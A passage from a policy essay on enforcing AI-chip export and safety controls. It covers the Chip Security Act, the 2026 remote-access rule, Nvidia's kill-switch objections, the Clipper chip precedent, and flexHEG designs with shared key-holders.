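The change to reporting is more serious. The July 2025 draft would have required a licence holder to tell the Bureau promptly if it had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had a different user or showed signs of tampering. The March text also made reporting compulsory, but for cases where a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted. In June, the wording changed from "includes a reporting requirement" to "may include a reporting requirement". If Commerce omits the requirement, Nvidia would have no duty under this Act to report failed location checks, even if 500 chips failed them.

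Even a compulsory reporting rule would work better against smugglers than against the chip maker, because a company that had deliberately helped a customer escape the checks would be unlikely to report itself. The rule would still help prosecutors afterwards. They often struggle to prove what a company knew, but if its records showed 500 failed checks and it had reported none, they would not need to prove that it intended to help a smuggler.

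Another change gives Commerce more freedom to require little. The March text, as Rehman quotes it, required mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text requires them to the extent consistent with Commerce's own recommendations to Congress, so if Commerce recommended only paperwork, paperwork might satisfy the law. Commerce could also waive any requirement if it determined, among other things, that the mechanisms placed an undue burden on American competitiveness. It would first have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis, which is stricter than the seven days' notice in the July 2025 draft.

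### What a small agency can inspect

The Bureau needs people to enforce whatever the law requires. Its enforcement arm had $87 million for all of fiscal 2025, an amount Nvidia now takes in as revenue in less than two hours. The Bureau's 1,840 checks on buyers that year had to cover every kind of controlled export.

Location checks could help the Bureau choose where to inspect. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, said in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) that the Bureau "has no idea which chips they should be targeting" once the chips are overseas. A timing check would separate chips that are very likely where they should be from those worth investigating.

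Suppose 1,000 data centres hold covered chips, 20 of them have diverted some, and the Bureau can visit 50 a year. If it picks sites at random, it should expect to find one of the 20. If location checks first clear 900 honest sites, the other 100 include all 20 offenders, and 50 visits should find 10. But if the maker runs the checks and has arranged for the 20 offenders to pass, the inspectors will visit only honest data centres whose chips happened to reply slowly. They will find no offenders, a worse result than they could expect from picking sites at random.

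Once inspectors arrive, they don't have to examine every chip. If they choose *n* chips at random from a reliable list, and a fraction *f* of the chips on it are missing, the chance that they pick at least one missing chip is about:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

In a data centre that should have 10,000 chips but has lost 500, *f* is 5%, and asking to see 60 chips gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 50 are missing, the chance falls to 26%, and inspectors would need to ask for about 600 chips to reach 95%. An inspector can do this in a day or two if each chip can sign a reply to prove it isn't a dummy. But the calculation only works for chips on the list. If the maker never recorded the diverted chips as sold, inspectors will miss them however many chips they examine.

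The visits also have to be unpredictable. Rehman objects that the bill's wording, "periodic" inspections, would allow regular, announced visits, whereas nuclear inspectors also make surprise ones. An operator with a month's warning could borrow chips from another site or, like the alleged smugglers, set up dummy servers. Commerce could fix this in its regulations, since "periodic" doesn't rule out surprise visits. It would also need the host country's cooperation to inspect data centres abroad, for example in Kuala Lumpur.

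Commerce will probably favor having chips signal their location because it is the cheapest option in the Center for Security and Emerging Technology's September 2026 comparison. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the landmark servers would cost at most $12.5 million a year, about a seventh of the enforcement arm's 2025 budget. The Bureau could afford to run the servers itself at that price, and the savings would not justify letting Nvidia run them.

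### When a seller can police its buyers

Governments often make one private party answer for the misconduct of another. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman asked when this works. He used "gatekeeper" to mean a third party that can prevent wrongdoing by refusing to cooperate, as an accountant does by declining to approve false accounts. He distinguished bouncers, who keep wrongdoers out, from chaperones, who watch over a continuing relationship. A chip maker acts as a bouncer when it checks buyers before a sale and as a chaperone when it tracks chips or renews their licences.

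Kraakman thought gatekeeping was likely to succeed under four conditions. First, ordinary penalties cannot deter the wrongdoers directly. Second, the gatekeepers don't have enough private reason to stop the misconduct anyway. Third, the gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, regardless of what the wrongdoers want or what alternatives they have. Fourth, legal rules can make the gatekeepers detect it at a reasonable cost.

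Chip smuggling easily meets the first condition, because many of the buyers are in China, where US prosecutors can't reach them. It also meets the second, because a maker earns money from the sale even if the chip later disappears. A safety rule would often meet both for similar reasons.

Nvidia's dominance helps with the third, because a suspicious customer that Nvidia refuses has far fewer other places to buy chips than one refused by a small maker. The customer can still go to a reseller, though, so Nvidia's refusal is only effective if its partners refuse the same customers. Megaspeed continued to receive chips after Nvidia banned it, which suggests that partners don't do this in practice unless the law requires Nvidia to pass its refusals on to them.

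Dominance also makes it harder to be sure that a chip maker is willing to enforce the rules. An accountant who approves a fraud usually gets only a fee, while the client keeps most of the proceeds, so a moderate threat to their reputation or licence may be enough to deter the accountant. A chip maker receives the price of every chip, most of it profit, so it can gain more from a smuggler's orders than the smuggler does. Deterring Nvidia would therefore take far larger penalties than deterring an accountant, and those penalties might be harder to impose on a company that the whole industry depends on.

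On the fourth condition, detection looks affordable for a location rule, because the technology costs a few million dollars a year. It looks much less affordable for a rule about dangerous training, because the maker would have to find out what its customers' chips were computing. This is technically difficult, and customers would have good reasons to object.

The theory also assumes that the gatekeeper and the wrongdoer are different parties, so it gives good reason to make Nvidia police Megaspeed but not to make Nvidia police itself. If the chip maker breaks the rule, the law needs another gatekeeper, such as a foundry, a cloud company or an auditor.

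### The remote-access rule

The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on remote access tests how well chip suppliers act as gatekeepers. Since 19 November, a supplier has needed a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. Megaspeed imported more than 23 times that number of newer, faster chips in one month.

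The rule also applies after chips are sold. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a data centre may need a licence if it later starts renting its chips to such customers, even if it took no part in the original export. Data centres that already served them have 90 days to obtain one. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts recipients headquartered in the United States. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the exemption requires monthly reports.

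Sellers now have to ask about their customers' customers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a seller that wants to show it had no knowledge of a forbidden use should obtain and keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the seller has a red flag to resolve before shipping. Katten states the consequence more strongly, saying the law presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use.

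This weakens the incentive to ask no questions, because missing records now count against the seller. An investigator could also check Nvidia's records on a data centre against the data centre's own for discrepancies. But the records still come from companies that profit from the business, and a false customer list may look as complete as an honest one. A Chinese developer could also rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres, all of which would stay below the threshold. Connecting the chips for one training run would be slow and awkward, but the developer could still use them for many smaller jobs.

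The rule may also face a court challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau used to advise that providing computing power was not subject to the export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The Bureau had also backed a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. The Bureau's announcement (BIS, 2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue it.

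The same rule makes foundries screen orders from chip designers. When a designer without government approval orders an advanced chip, the foundry must presume that it is a restricted AI chip, and the November changes give the foundry fewer ways to rebut that presumption. The check is suited to catching front companies like the ones Huawei allegedly used to order from TSMC. It would do little about an established maker such as Nvidia, because its chips are already known to be AI chips and the foundry never sees their firmware.

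### Congress, informants and operating licences

The AI Overwatch Act would restrain the government as well as chip makers. As introduced in the House, the bill would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain chip exports to China, and Congress could block a licence by enacting a joint resolution in that time (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). This would make it harder for a chip maker to get a licence just because the department favours it. But a joint resolution normally needs the president's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto, and a president whose own officials wanted to grant the licence would probably veto it.

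The current version of the bill goes further and bans some sales outright. Lau and colleagues describe the ban as permanent, whereas Eastland gives a minimum of 18 months. The revised drafts that circulated in November may explain the difference. The bill would also restrict Chinese companies' remote access to chips abroad, which would give the November rule a firmer legal basis. A ban leaves the seller less discretion than a licence system and is easier to check, because officials only need to establish whether a chip went to China, not whether its buyer was trustworthy. It does not address chips that are sold to an approved country and then diverted.

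The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay informants. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, it copies the Securities and Exchange Commission's rewards for reporting financial crime and would let people report anonymously. Of the measures in this section, rewards best fit a secret bypass by the chip maker, because an engineer who has seen special firmware for one customer, or a salesperson who was told to stop asking questions, knows things that a warehouse inspection would miss. But the Act would reward only reports of export violations, so an engineer who reported that her company had lifted a training limit for a customer in Texas would receive nothing unless the safety rule offered its own rewards.

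Representative Bill Foster's planned bill would come closest to a safety rule. In May 2025, he told Reuters he wanted regulators to track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act adopted the tracking but not the block on unlicensed chips. Foster now plans to return to operating licences in 2027. Licences would let the government act on a failed location check, but they would rely more on the maker's firmware than anything in the current bills. To bind Nvidia as well as its customers, the law would have to say who issues the licences and give someone outside Nvidia the right to examine the firmware that reads them, including the versions on customers' machines.

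## The case against giving chip makers this power

Foster's licensing plan would let a government stop a chip from working, and many critics think nobody should have that power. They think the controls could do more damage than the misuse they target. In August 2025, Nvidia made the best-known version of this case in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a blog post that MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) attributes to the company's chief security officer, David Reber Jr.

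### Nvidia's argument

Reber first argues that a built-in control is a single point of failure. Good security uses several layers so that one flaw can't bring down the whole system, but a switch that works on every chip gives an attacker one thing to break. A switch wired into the circuits is also permanent.

Reber argues that attackers would find such a control, and calls it "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". When researchers discovered Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in ordinary processors, governments and companies worked together to remove the danger. Reber thinks it makes no sense to require companies to fix accidental flaws and then ask them to add deliberate ones. An attack could have serious consequences, because Nvidia's GPUs run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars.

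The last premise is that trust in the product would fall. Reber compares a GPU with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. He does not object to software that customers choose to install, such as a tool for finding a lost phone.

The first premise holds for any control that can stop a chip. Suppose every chip needs a new operating licence each week, with renewals spread evenly over the seven days. If an attack takes the licence provider offline for one day, about a seventh of the chips stop, and if the outage lasts a week, they all do. With four-week licences, a week's outage would stop only a quarter of them, but a smuggler could run a stolen chip for longer.

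A location check fails differently, because it has no means of stopping the chip.

| Control | If an attacker blocks the checking or licensing service | If an attacker steals the relevant secret key |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Records are missing, but chips keep running | A chip can appear to be somewhere else |
| Operating licence in firmware | Chips stop as their licences run out | Forbidden chips can run |
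| Embedded off-switches | Chips stop, and no firmware update can remove the blocks | Forbidden chips can run, and nobody can change the public number wired into them |

CAIS Action Fund's main reply to Nvidia is that a timing check would establish a chip's position to within about 50 miles without reading the customer's data or slowing the chip down. The check could also use the secure channels Nvidia already provides for attestation.

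Firmware that answers location queries over a network can contain bugs, and a serious one could let an attacker do more than ask where the chip is. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes the Chip Security Act, also worries that a flaw could reveal where sensitive systems are, because American and allied governments use the same chips. Chip makers could reduce this danger by leaving the feature out of firmware for those governments, but they would then have to maintain another version.

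Supporters also point out that makers already control firmware. Anyone who stole Nvidia's signing key today could sign code that damages its chips, so the industry already lives with a single point of failure. They are right, but a licensing service would add a second one, and the existing risk isn't a reason to ignore the new one. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each had an independent 1% chance of a serious failure every year, the chance of at least one over ten years would rise from about 10% to about 18%.

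### What the Chip Security Act would require

Both sides have exaggerated what the Act does about kill switches. CAIS Action Fund claims the Act "explicitly forbids" them, but the clause it quotes only means that the Act does not require them.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy errs in the other direction by concluding that the Senate's 2025 version would in effect have makers install a kill switch. That version only told the Commerce and Defense Departments to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, and the June 2026 text leaves adoption optional.

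The Center's worry that location checks could lead to further controls is more reasonable. It notes that RAND and CNAS had already proposed controls that limit what chips can do, and Foster now plans a bill along those lines. A customer who accepts location checks in 2027 has no guarantee that Congress won't require more later.

The Act covers only data-centre hardware, so it would exempt many of the machines on Reber's list, such as game consoles. But it might still affect a hospital that rents GPUs from a cloud company, and the Center warns that lives could be at risk if a hospital's system had no backup when its chips stopped. A licensing law would need to deal with this, perhaps by giving hospitals long licences or letting their chips slow down instead of stopping.

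### What went wrong with the Clipper chip

Reber's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US government announced in 1993. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that AT&T had designed a device that encrypted telephone calls, and officials feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The NSA hurriedly designed an alternative that encrypted calls but gave the government a way to decrypt them. AT&T agreed to use it, and the government promised to buy many of the devices. Products with the chip would also be freely exportable, while other strong encryption needed an arms-export licence.

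Each chip had its own secret number, the unit key, which the government could reconstruct. At the start of a call, the two devices agreed on a secret session key for that call alone. The chip then sent a 128-bit block of data, encrypted with a key common to all the chips, for the police to use if they were listening. The block held the chip's serial number (32 bits), the session key encrypted with the unit key (80 bits), and a checksum (16 bits), a short number for detecting errors or tampering.

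To listen in, the police would decrypt the block, read the serial number, and take it to two government agencies. Each agency held one share of the unit key, and both shares were needed to reconstruct it. The unit key decrypted the session key, which decrypted the call.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that very little stopped a user from sending a false block. The receiving chip didn't have the sender's unit key, so it couldn't check whether the encrypted session key was real. It relied on the 16-bit checksum, which had only 65,536 possible values. A user could try random blocks on their own chip until one passed, which would take about 65,536 attempts on average. The other person's device would accept the false block, but the police would learn nothing from it.

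The government replied on 2 June 1994, in NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*. It quoted Blaze's remark that a 28-minute delay was too long for setting up a phone call, and said its researchers had known a determined user could defeat the feature. With a 32-bit checksum instead of a 16-bit one, the same search would have taken 65,536 times as long, or about three and a half years.

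Blaze's method let users keep the strong encryption while shutting the government out. As he stated in the 1994 paper, it did not let anyone read other people's calls. Critics of on-chip mechanisms often misdescribe this discovery. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy says the flaw "allowed unauthorized access through this very backdoor", and Reber says flaws in the system could have let malicious parties tamper with the software.

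Clipper is therefore some evidence that users will escape a built-in control, but poor evidence that attackers will take one over. The risk of escape should worry supporters of operating licences, because the equivalent would be a GPU that passes every licence check while doing unlicensed work.

Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed even without this flaw. Thieves and spies would have had a strong incentive to attack the government's growing store of keys. The same objection applies to AI chips if one office keeps the key that authorises all of them. He also thinks the market would have rejected Clipper on cost, because it needed special hardware while software was making encryption almost free. AI chips don't face that problem, since nobody can replace a data centre full of GPUs with free software.

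### China's questions about the H20

Reber's claim about trust had some support when he made it. Fortune (2025) reported that on 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in its H20 chip, which the agency said could be tracked and turned off remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors giving anyone "a remote way to access or control them".

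According to TRT World, the Chinese regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. The Chip Security Act was only a bill at the time, so proposing controls was enough to give China a reason, or an excuse, to question the product.

It is hard to say which it was, because China was also trying to build its own chip industry. BGR's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Claims The Company Now Has 'Zero Percent' Market* cites a December 2025 Financial Times report that China had drawn up a list of approved hardware suppliers that included Huawei and Cambricon but not Nvidia. A government that wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips could have found another complaint even if Congress had never mentioned tracking.

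Customers elsewhere can't easily confirm Nvidia's denial either, so they have to take its word for what its signed firmware does. A mandatory control might even improve matters if outsiders could read its code and test it, because customers would know what they were getting. But a control that was secret, or that only the maker could inspect, would justify their suspicion.

Nvidia's practice has also moved away from Reber's position. He defended software features on the grounds that users control them, and customers could choose whether to install the location software described in The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. Since November 2026, Nvidia has said that some overseas cloud companies must use Fleet Intelligence. That still isn't a kill switch, but those companies no longer have the choice that Reber thought important.

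### Would buyers turn to Chinese chips?

The commercial objection is that controls would make American chips less attractive and let China take over the market. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy expects controls to require extra components, use more power and slow chips down, and thinks some countries would turn to other suppliers, including Chinese ones. New security hardware might cause these problems, but they are much less likely with a timing check that is installed through a software update and runs occasionally.

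Huang has often used Nvidia's losses in China as a warning. In October 2025 he said the company's share of the market had fallen from 95% to zero, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia’s China market share fallen to zero*. He again put it at zero in May 2026. The research firm IDC's figures are much higher, as reported in HWSW's *Megcsipkedték a kínai gyártók az Nvidiát a helyi piacon* for 2025 and in Baptista and Pan's *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* for early 2026.

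| Estimate | Nvidia's share in China | Huawei's share in China |
|---|---|---|
| Huang, October 2025 | 0% | Not given |
| IDC, all of 2025 | 55% | About 20% |
| Huang, May 2026 | 0% | Not given |
| IDC, January to June 2026 | 34% | 28% |

The figures differ partly because they count different things. Huang was counting only Nvidia's direct sales to Chinese customers, according to Exame's *Nvidia zerou participação no mercado chinês de aceleradores de IA, diz CEO* (2026). IDC counts chips shipped in China, and put Nvidia's total at 678,000 for the first half of 2026. It did not specify the models or whether the total included smuggled chips. Resellers, old stock and smuggling could all help explain the gap, but nobody has published a breakdown.

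Direct sales to China also rose from zero. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping them without explaining why (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*). Those sales were about 2% of its data-centre revenue for the quarter. *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express) reports that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China.

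By either count, Nvidia has lost much of the Chinese market and Huawei has gained, because Washington restricted the best chips and Beijing discouraged companies from buying the rest. No buyer has yet had to choose between an Nvidia chip with a mandatory location check and a Chinese chip without one, so the figures are weak evidence of how many would switch.

Buyers outside China would also have trouble finding enough Chinese chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia ships about 20 times as much computing power as Huawei, so if a tenth of Nvidia's business moved to Huawei, Huawei would have to roughly triple its shipments. It may manage that in a few years, so the objection is stronger against a permanent rule than against one starting in 2027.

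CAIS Action Fund thinks location checks would help American exports. The government has to block sales to countries where smuggling is common or accept that some chips will disappear, but with the checks it could let honest buyers in Malaysia have more chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* likewise expects that owners could use the checks to show they still have their chips, with less paperwork. These benefits would only come if the US government relaxed its licensing in return, which the Chip Security Act doesn't require it to do.

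### A power to switch off other people's chips

Critics also fear that a chip maker or government would use these powers too harshly, or for purposes unrelated to safety.

Suppose a country runs its hospitals' and banks' AI systems on 100,000 GPUs that need weekly licences from Washington. In a trade dispute, the US government could threaten to stop renewing the licences, which would leave every chip idle within a week. A chip maker that issued the licences could delay them for a cloud company that had started buying from AMD, and blame a technical problem. Both could do this by withholding licences, without sending a shutdown command or breaking into a data centre.

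Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) explains why America's allies might take this seriously. President Trump scrapped the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 and relaxed controls on some advanced chips, while Congress pushed to tighten them. Because US policy is so unpredictable, Chatham House advises other countries to be careful about relying on AI infrastructure they don't control.

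One reply is that hardware restrictions are already common. CNAS (2024) gives the example of the iPhone, whose hardware keeps unauthorised applications off the device, and says that Google uses a similar mechanism to check that the chips in its data centres haven't been compromised. Most people accept both. But Google is checking its own machines, and an iPhone owner who dislikes Apple's restrictions can buy another phone, while a country with 100,000 GPUs can't replace them in a week.

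Licensing would give Nvidia more power over its customers than it has now. The more important reply to critics is that Nvidia already has some of the power they fear, because it signs the firmware. But an owner who distrusted the company could decline to install an update that disabled its chips and keep running the old version. A chip that needs an operating licence stops unless its owner receives a new one, so the owner could no longer protect itself by doing nothing.

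A chip maker that can stop a smuggler's chip by withholding its licence can stop an honest customer's chip the same way, so designers can't remove this danger without weakening the control. They can limit it, for example with licences that last months or a legal right to appeal before a chip stops. A location check avoids most of the danger because a hostile maker could only lie about where the chip was. The lie could still lead officials to cut off an honest customer, but the customer could invite an inspector to confirm the chip's location.

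In response to fears of government surveillance, CAIS Action Fund stresses that companies would hold the location data and report to the government only when they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This limits what officials can see, but it also gives the chip maker more control over the evidence of its own violations.

### Lennart Heim and the limits of on-chip mechanisms

A person can accept all of these replies and still doubt that controls on chips would achieve much. Lennart Heim, a RAND researcher, questions how far regulators can rely on chips, though he helped write some of the main work in favour of regulating computing power, including *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*.

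The working paper by Baker and colleagues treats security features inside chips as one of six layers of verification. The others include separate monitoring devices and measures that rely on people, such as interviews or whistleblower programmes. The paper recommends several layers so that one can still work when another fails. It also warns that the whole approach needs safeguards against abuse and the concentration of power, and that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies. A government that mandated chip controls now and dropped its other checks would be relying on the least proven layer.

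Location checks also can't identify who is using a chip, even if they work perfectly. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out that a chip in Singapore could belong to Google's or Microsoft's regional cloud, or to a shell company training a model for a Chinese developer. The distance calculation gives the same result in both cases, so someone still has to investigate the user.

Chatham House is more sceptical of hardware controls in general. It argues that developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power, and cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released a competitive model despite export controls. It predicts that "any single point of control will be circumvented", and proposes adding limits on access to finished models and checks on cloud customers. Chatham House accepts that export controls do limit Chinese companies' computing resources, so DeepSeek is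 better evidence against relying on chip controls alone than against having them at all.

### Who should hold the keys

Critics and supporters of chip-based enforcement both worry about concentrated power. Chatham House says that an AI system is harder to corrupt if no single actor controls every layer. Baker and colleagues have the same worry, although they want verification to succeed. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes some of the most ambitious chip controls, with designs fully open to inspection and under multilateral control.

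Reber's argument supports the same conclusion. In his comparison, the dealer with the remote control would be Nvidia, or whoever gave it instructions. Neither Reber nor supporters of licensing defend leaving the remote control with the dealer. He concludes that nobody should have it, while they would divide it among several parties.

But that is close to the current situation, because only Nvidia can sign firmware for its chips. Rejecting every new mandate would avoid the added risks of a kill switch, but it wouldn't make Nvidia's signature any easier to check. Reber's claim that a single point of failure is always a bad idea should apply to the signing key too.

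Clipper suggests that dividing a key isn't enough to win people's trust. The government split each unit key between two agencies, but both answered to the same president, and critics still asked why they should trust the government with their keys. A licence key divided between Nvidia and the Commerce Department would look little better to a buyer in Kuala Lumpur, who would hold no share of it and couldn't stop the two from acting together.

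## Designs that need less trust in the maker

A chip maker would find it harder to bypass a control on its AI chips if several parties shared the control's keys and outsiders could examine the part that enforces the rules. The argument's fourth premise is that nothing else would stop a violation once the maker has cheated and outside pressure has failed. Several designs aim to make that premise false, some by moving enforcement into a component the maker doesn't control and others by monitoring the data centre without relying on the chip.

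### A second processor in a sealed enclosure

The most detailed proposal is for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. The researcher David Dalrymple came up with the initial idea, and ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned a three-part report on it. The first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), describes an AI chip sealed inside an enclosure with a second, much smaller chip called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could check them against a rule, encrypt them or stop them.

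Suppose the rule limits how many operations may go into one AI model. Thousands of chips contribute to a large model, so each guarantee processor has to know what the other chips have done. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the second part of the report, describes a method in which each guarantee processor keeps a log with one entry for every chip whose work could have influenced the data it holds. When it sends data to another chip, it attaches the log. The receiving processor copies any entries it lacks, and where both logs have an entry for the same chip, it keeps the larger number.

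The log keeps a separate entry for each chip to prevent double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. The true total is 3,000, but with only a running total, chip A would add the 3,000 it received to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. The log lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which add up to 3,000. For a million chips, the log would take up about 30 megabytes, very little compared with the data the chips already exchange.

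A developer could still stop just below the limit, save the partly trained model, and feed it back in as if it were new data. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose delaying outside data unless an auditor has vouched for it. They calculate that with a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ would take ten restarts and at least 30 months.

This arrangement needs less trust in the chip maker because the guarantee processor can check the AI chip's reports by repeating a random sample of its calculations and comparing the answers. Another company could make the guarantee processor, which is also small and simple enough for its designers to publish everything about it. A GPU maker would refuse to do that for a whole GPU.

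The extra security takes some computing power. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links to other GPUs would take the equivalent of about 3% of the chip's computing power. If the guarantee processor sat between the GPU and its memory, where it could monitor more, encryption would take about 11%. Ansari points out that nobody has published the overhead of passing all of a chip's data through a second processor. He also compares flexHEG's single enclosure with embedded off-switches, which are spread across the whole chip. The enclosure is easier to harden, but an attacker has only one thing to defeat.

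### How strong the enclosure has to be

The enclosure protects the guarantee processor from the chip's owner. Its walls might contain a fine conducting mesh, so that drilling through them changes an electrical measurement and sets off an alarm. The device then erases its secret keys and can also destroy the AI chip, for example by blowing microscopic fuses.

If a regulator only wants to know how owners have used their chips, tampering with a chip's enclosure only has to leave traces an inspector can find. Enforcing a rule against future training runs requires an enclosure that disables the chip before the owner can get past it, because the owner might not care about leaving traces.

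Secure enclosures already protect small devices that hold cryptographic keys for banks and governments. As of April 2025, IBM and Private Machines sold four devices with the highest rating under the US government's FIPS 140 standard, and nobody had publicly broken any of them. Petrie and Aarne still think a nation state could probably defeat the best enclosures available. AI chips are also harder to enclose because they give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and the air or liquid that cools them has to pass through the enclosure wall.

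One version of the enclosure would again require trust in the maker. The device would derive a secret key from the physical properties of the enclosure wall and use it to decrypt firmware the AI chip can't run without. Cutting the wall would destroy the key, and the chip would stop working. But anyone with an unencrypted copy of the firmware could restart every chip whose enclosure they had opened. Petrie and Aarne worry that one rogue employee of the maker could leak it. If the company were cheating, it could give the firmware to a customer.

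### Five key-holders instead of one

The guarantee processor would need new rules from time to time, and whoever can approve them controls the scheme. On ordinary chips, the maker has this control because it signs the firmware. The guarantee processor could instead require signatures from several parties, such as governments.

Suppose there are five key-holders and a change needs three signatures. If each holder has a 10% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others, the chance that at least three are corrupt is:

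10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086

The first term is the probability that exactly three of the five holders are corrupt, which can happen in ten ways. The other terms cover four and five corrupt holders. The total is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single holder.

Requiring more signatures makes a corrupt change less likely, but it also helps corrupt holders block a good one. The table gives the probability of each outcome for five holders.

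| Signatures required | Chance that corrupt holders can approve a change | Chance that corrupt holders can block a change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Petrie and colleagues suggest that guarantee processors might have to install an update every three months or so and stop the AI chip if they don't get one. If one government out of five could veto every update, it could shut down everyone's chips by not signing. A partial remedy is to require a large majority for a new set of rules but fewer signatures for, say, moving a limit within an agreed range.

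The 0.9% figure depends heavily on the holders being independent. Suppose each still has a 10% chance of being corrupt, but half of that comes from a single cause that would corrupt all five, such as pressure from a powerful ally. The chance of a corrupt change rises to about 5.1%. If three of the holders are agencies of the same government, and that government has a 10% chance of ordering them to cheat, sharing the key is no safer than giving it to one holder with a 10% chance of being corrupt.

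Sharing the key also fails if the maker can supply chips that ignore it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it supplies them. With five independent key-holders, the chance that the rule fails, through either the keys or the chips, is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9914, or about 11%. That is slightly worse than relying on one key-holder and an honest maker. If outsiders caught nine out of ten such attempts before they did harm, the chance would fall to about 1.9%. Most of the benefit of sharing keys therefore depends on somebody checking the hardware.

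The maker of the AI chip could try to bypass the guarantee processor even if another company made it. The chip maker could add a hidden network connection that avoids the processor, or ship some chips without the processor. It could also add a false device to the list of genuine devices that each guarantee processor would use to decide where it may send data. The maker normally provides such a list, as Nvidia does for offline checks of its GPUs. Petrie and Aarne propose that every party monitoring production publish its own list, so that a device on only the maker's list would stand out.

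Shared control also remains a proposal. In April 2026 Ansari rated joint approval of training runs as speculative, the lowest of his four grades, because no prototype exists. Nobody has settled who would sign the approvals or what should happen when a signatory doesn't respond.

### Open designs for the security parts

Designers of a guarantee processor could build on OpenTitan and Caliptra, which are open-source designs for a root of trust, the part of a chip that protects its keys and checks its firmware. Anyone can inspect these designs for flaws.

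*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the third part of the flexHEG report, explains why open designs may be safer than a chip maker's own. Chip makers hurry to release products before their competitors, so they cut back on security testing, and most buyers can't tell. An open project can take its time and let outside experts review each decision. These projects have limited resources, but a government or a philanthropist could fix that fairly cheaply.

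Publishing a design doesn't guarantee that its authors were honest. People have long suspected the NSA of planting subtle weaknesses in DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, two public encryption standards that experts worldwide could read. Aarne and Petrie propose having countries that distrust each other review a design together and justify every choice, since a planted weakness tends to involve a choice that is hard to justify. They expect this to work better for circuits and code than for enclosures, where the science is less settled.

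If countries couldn't work together even on that, two rival blocs could each build a guarantee processor to the same specification. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one would be useless without a matching backdoor in the other, so a country outside both blocs could trust the device unless it thought the blocs were colluding. Doubling the security parts might raise their cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's. But either bloc could stop the other's chips by making its own processor give wrong answers. A third processor would help, because the device could accept any output that two of the three agreed on.

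Nvidia could also publish more about its own security parts. Each of its GPUs already has a small processor that communicates with the server's main software and can access everything in the GPU. Petrie and colleagues want companies to make designs like this open source. That would let outsiders find honest mistakes, but they would still not know whether the chip in a particular server matched the published design.

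### Photographing finished chips

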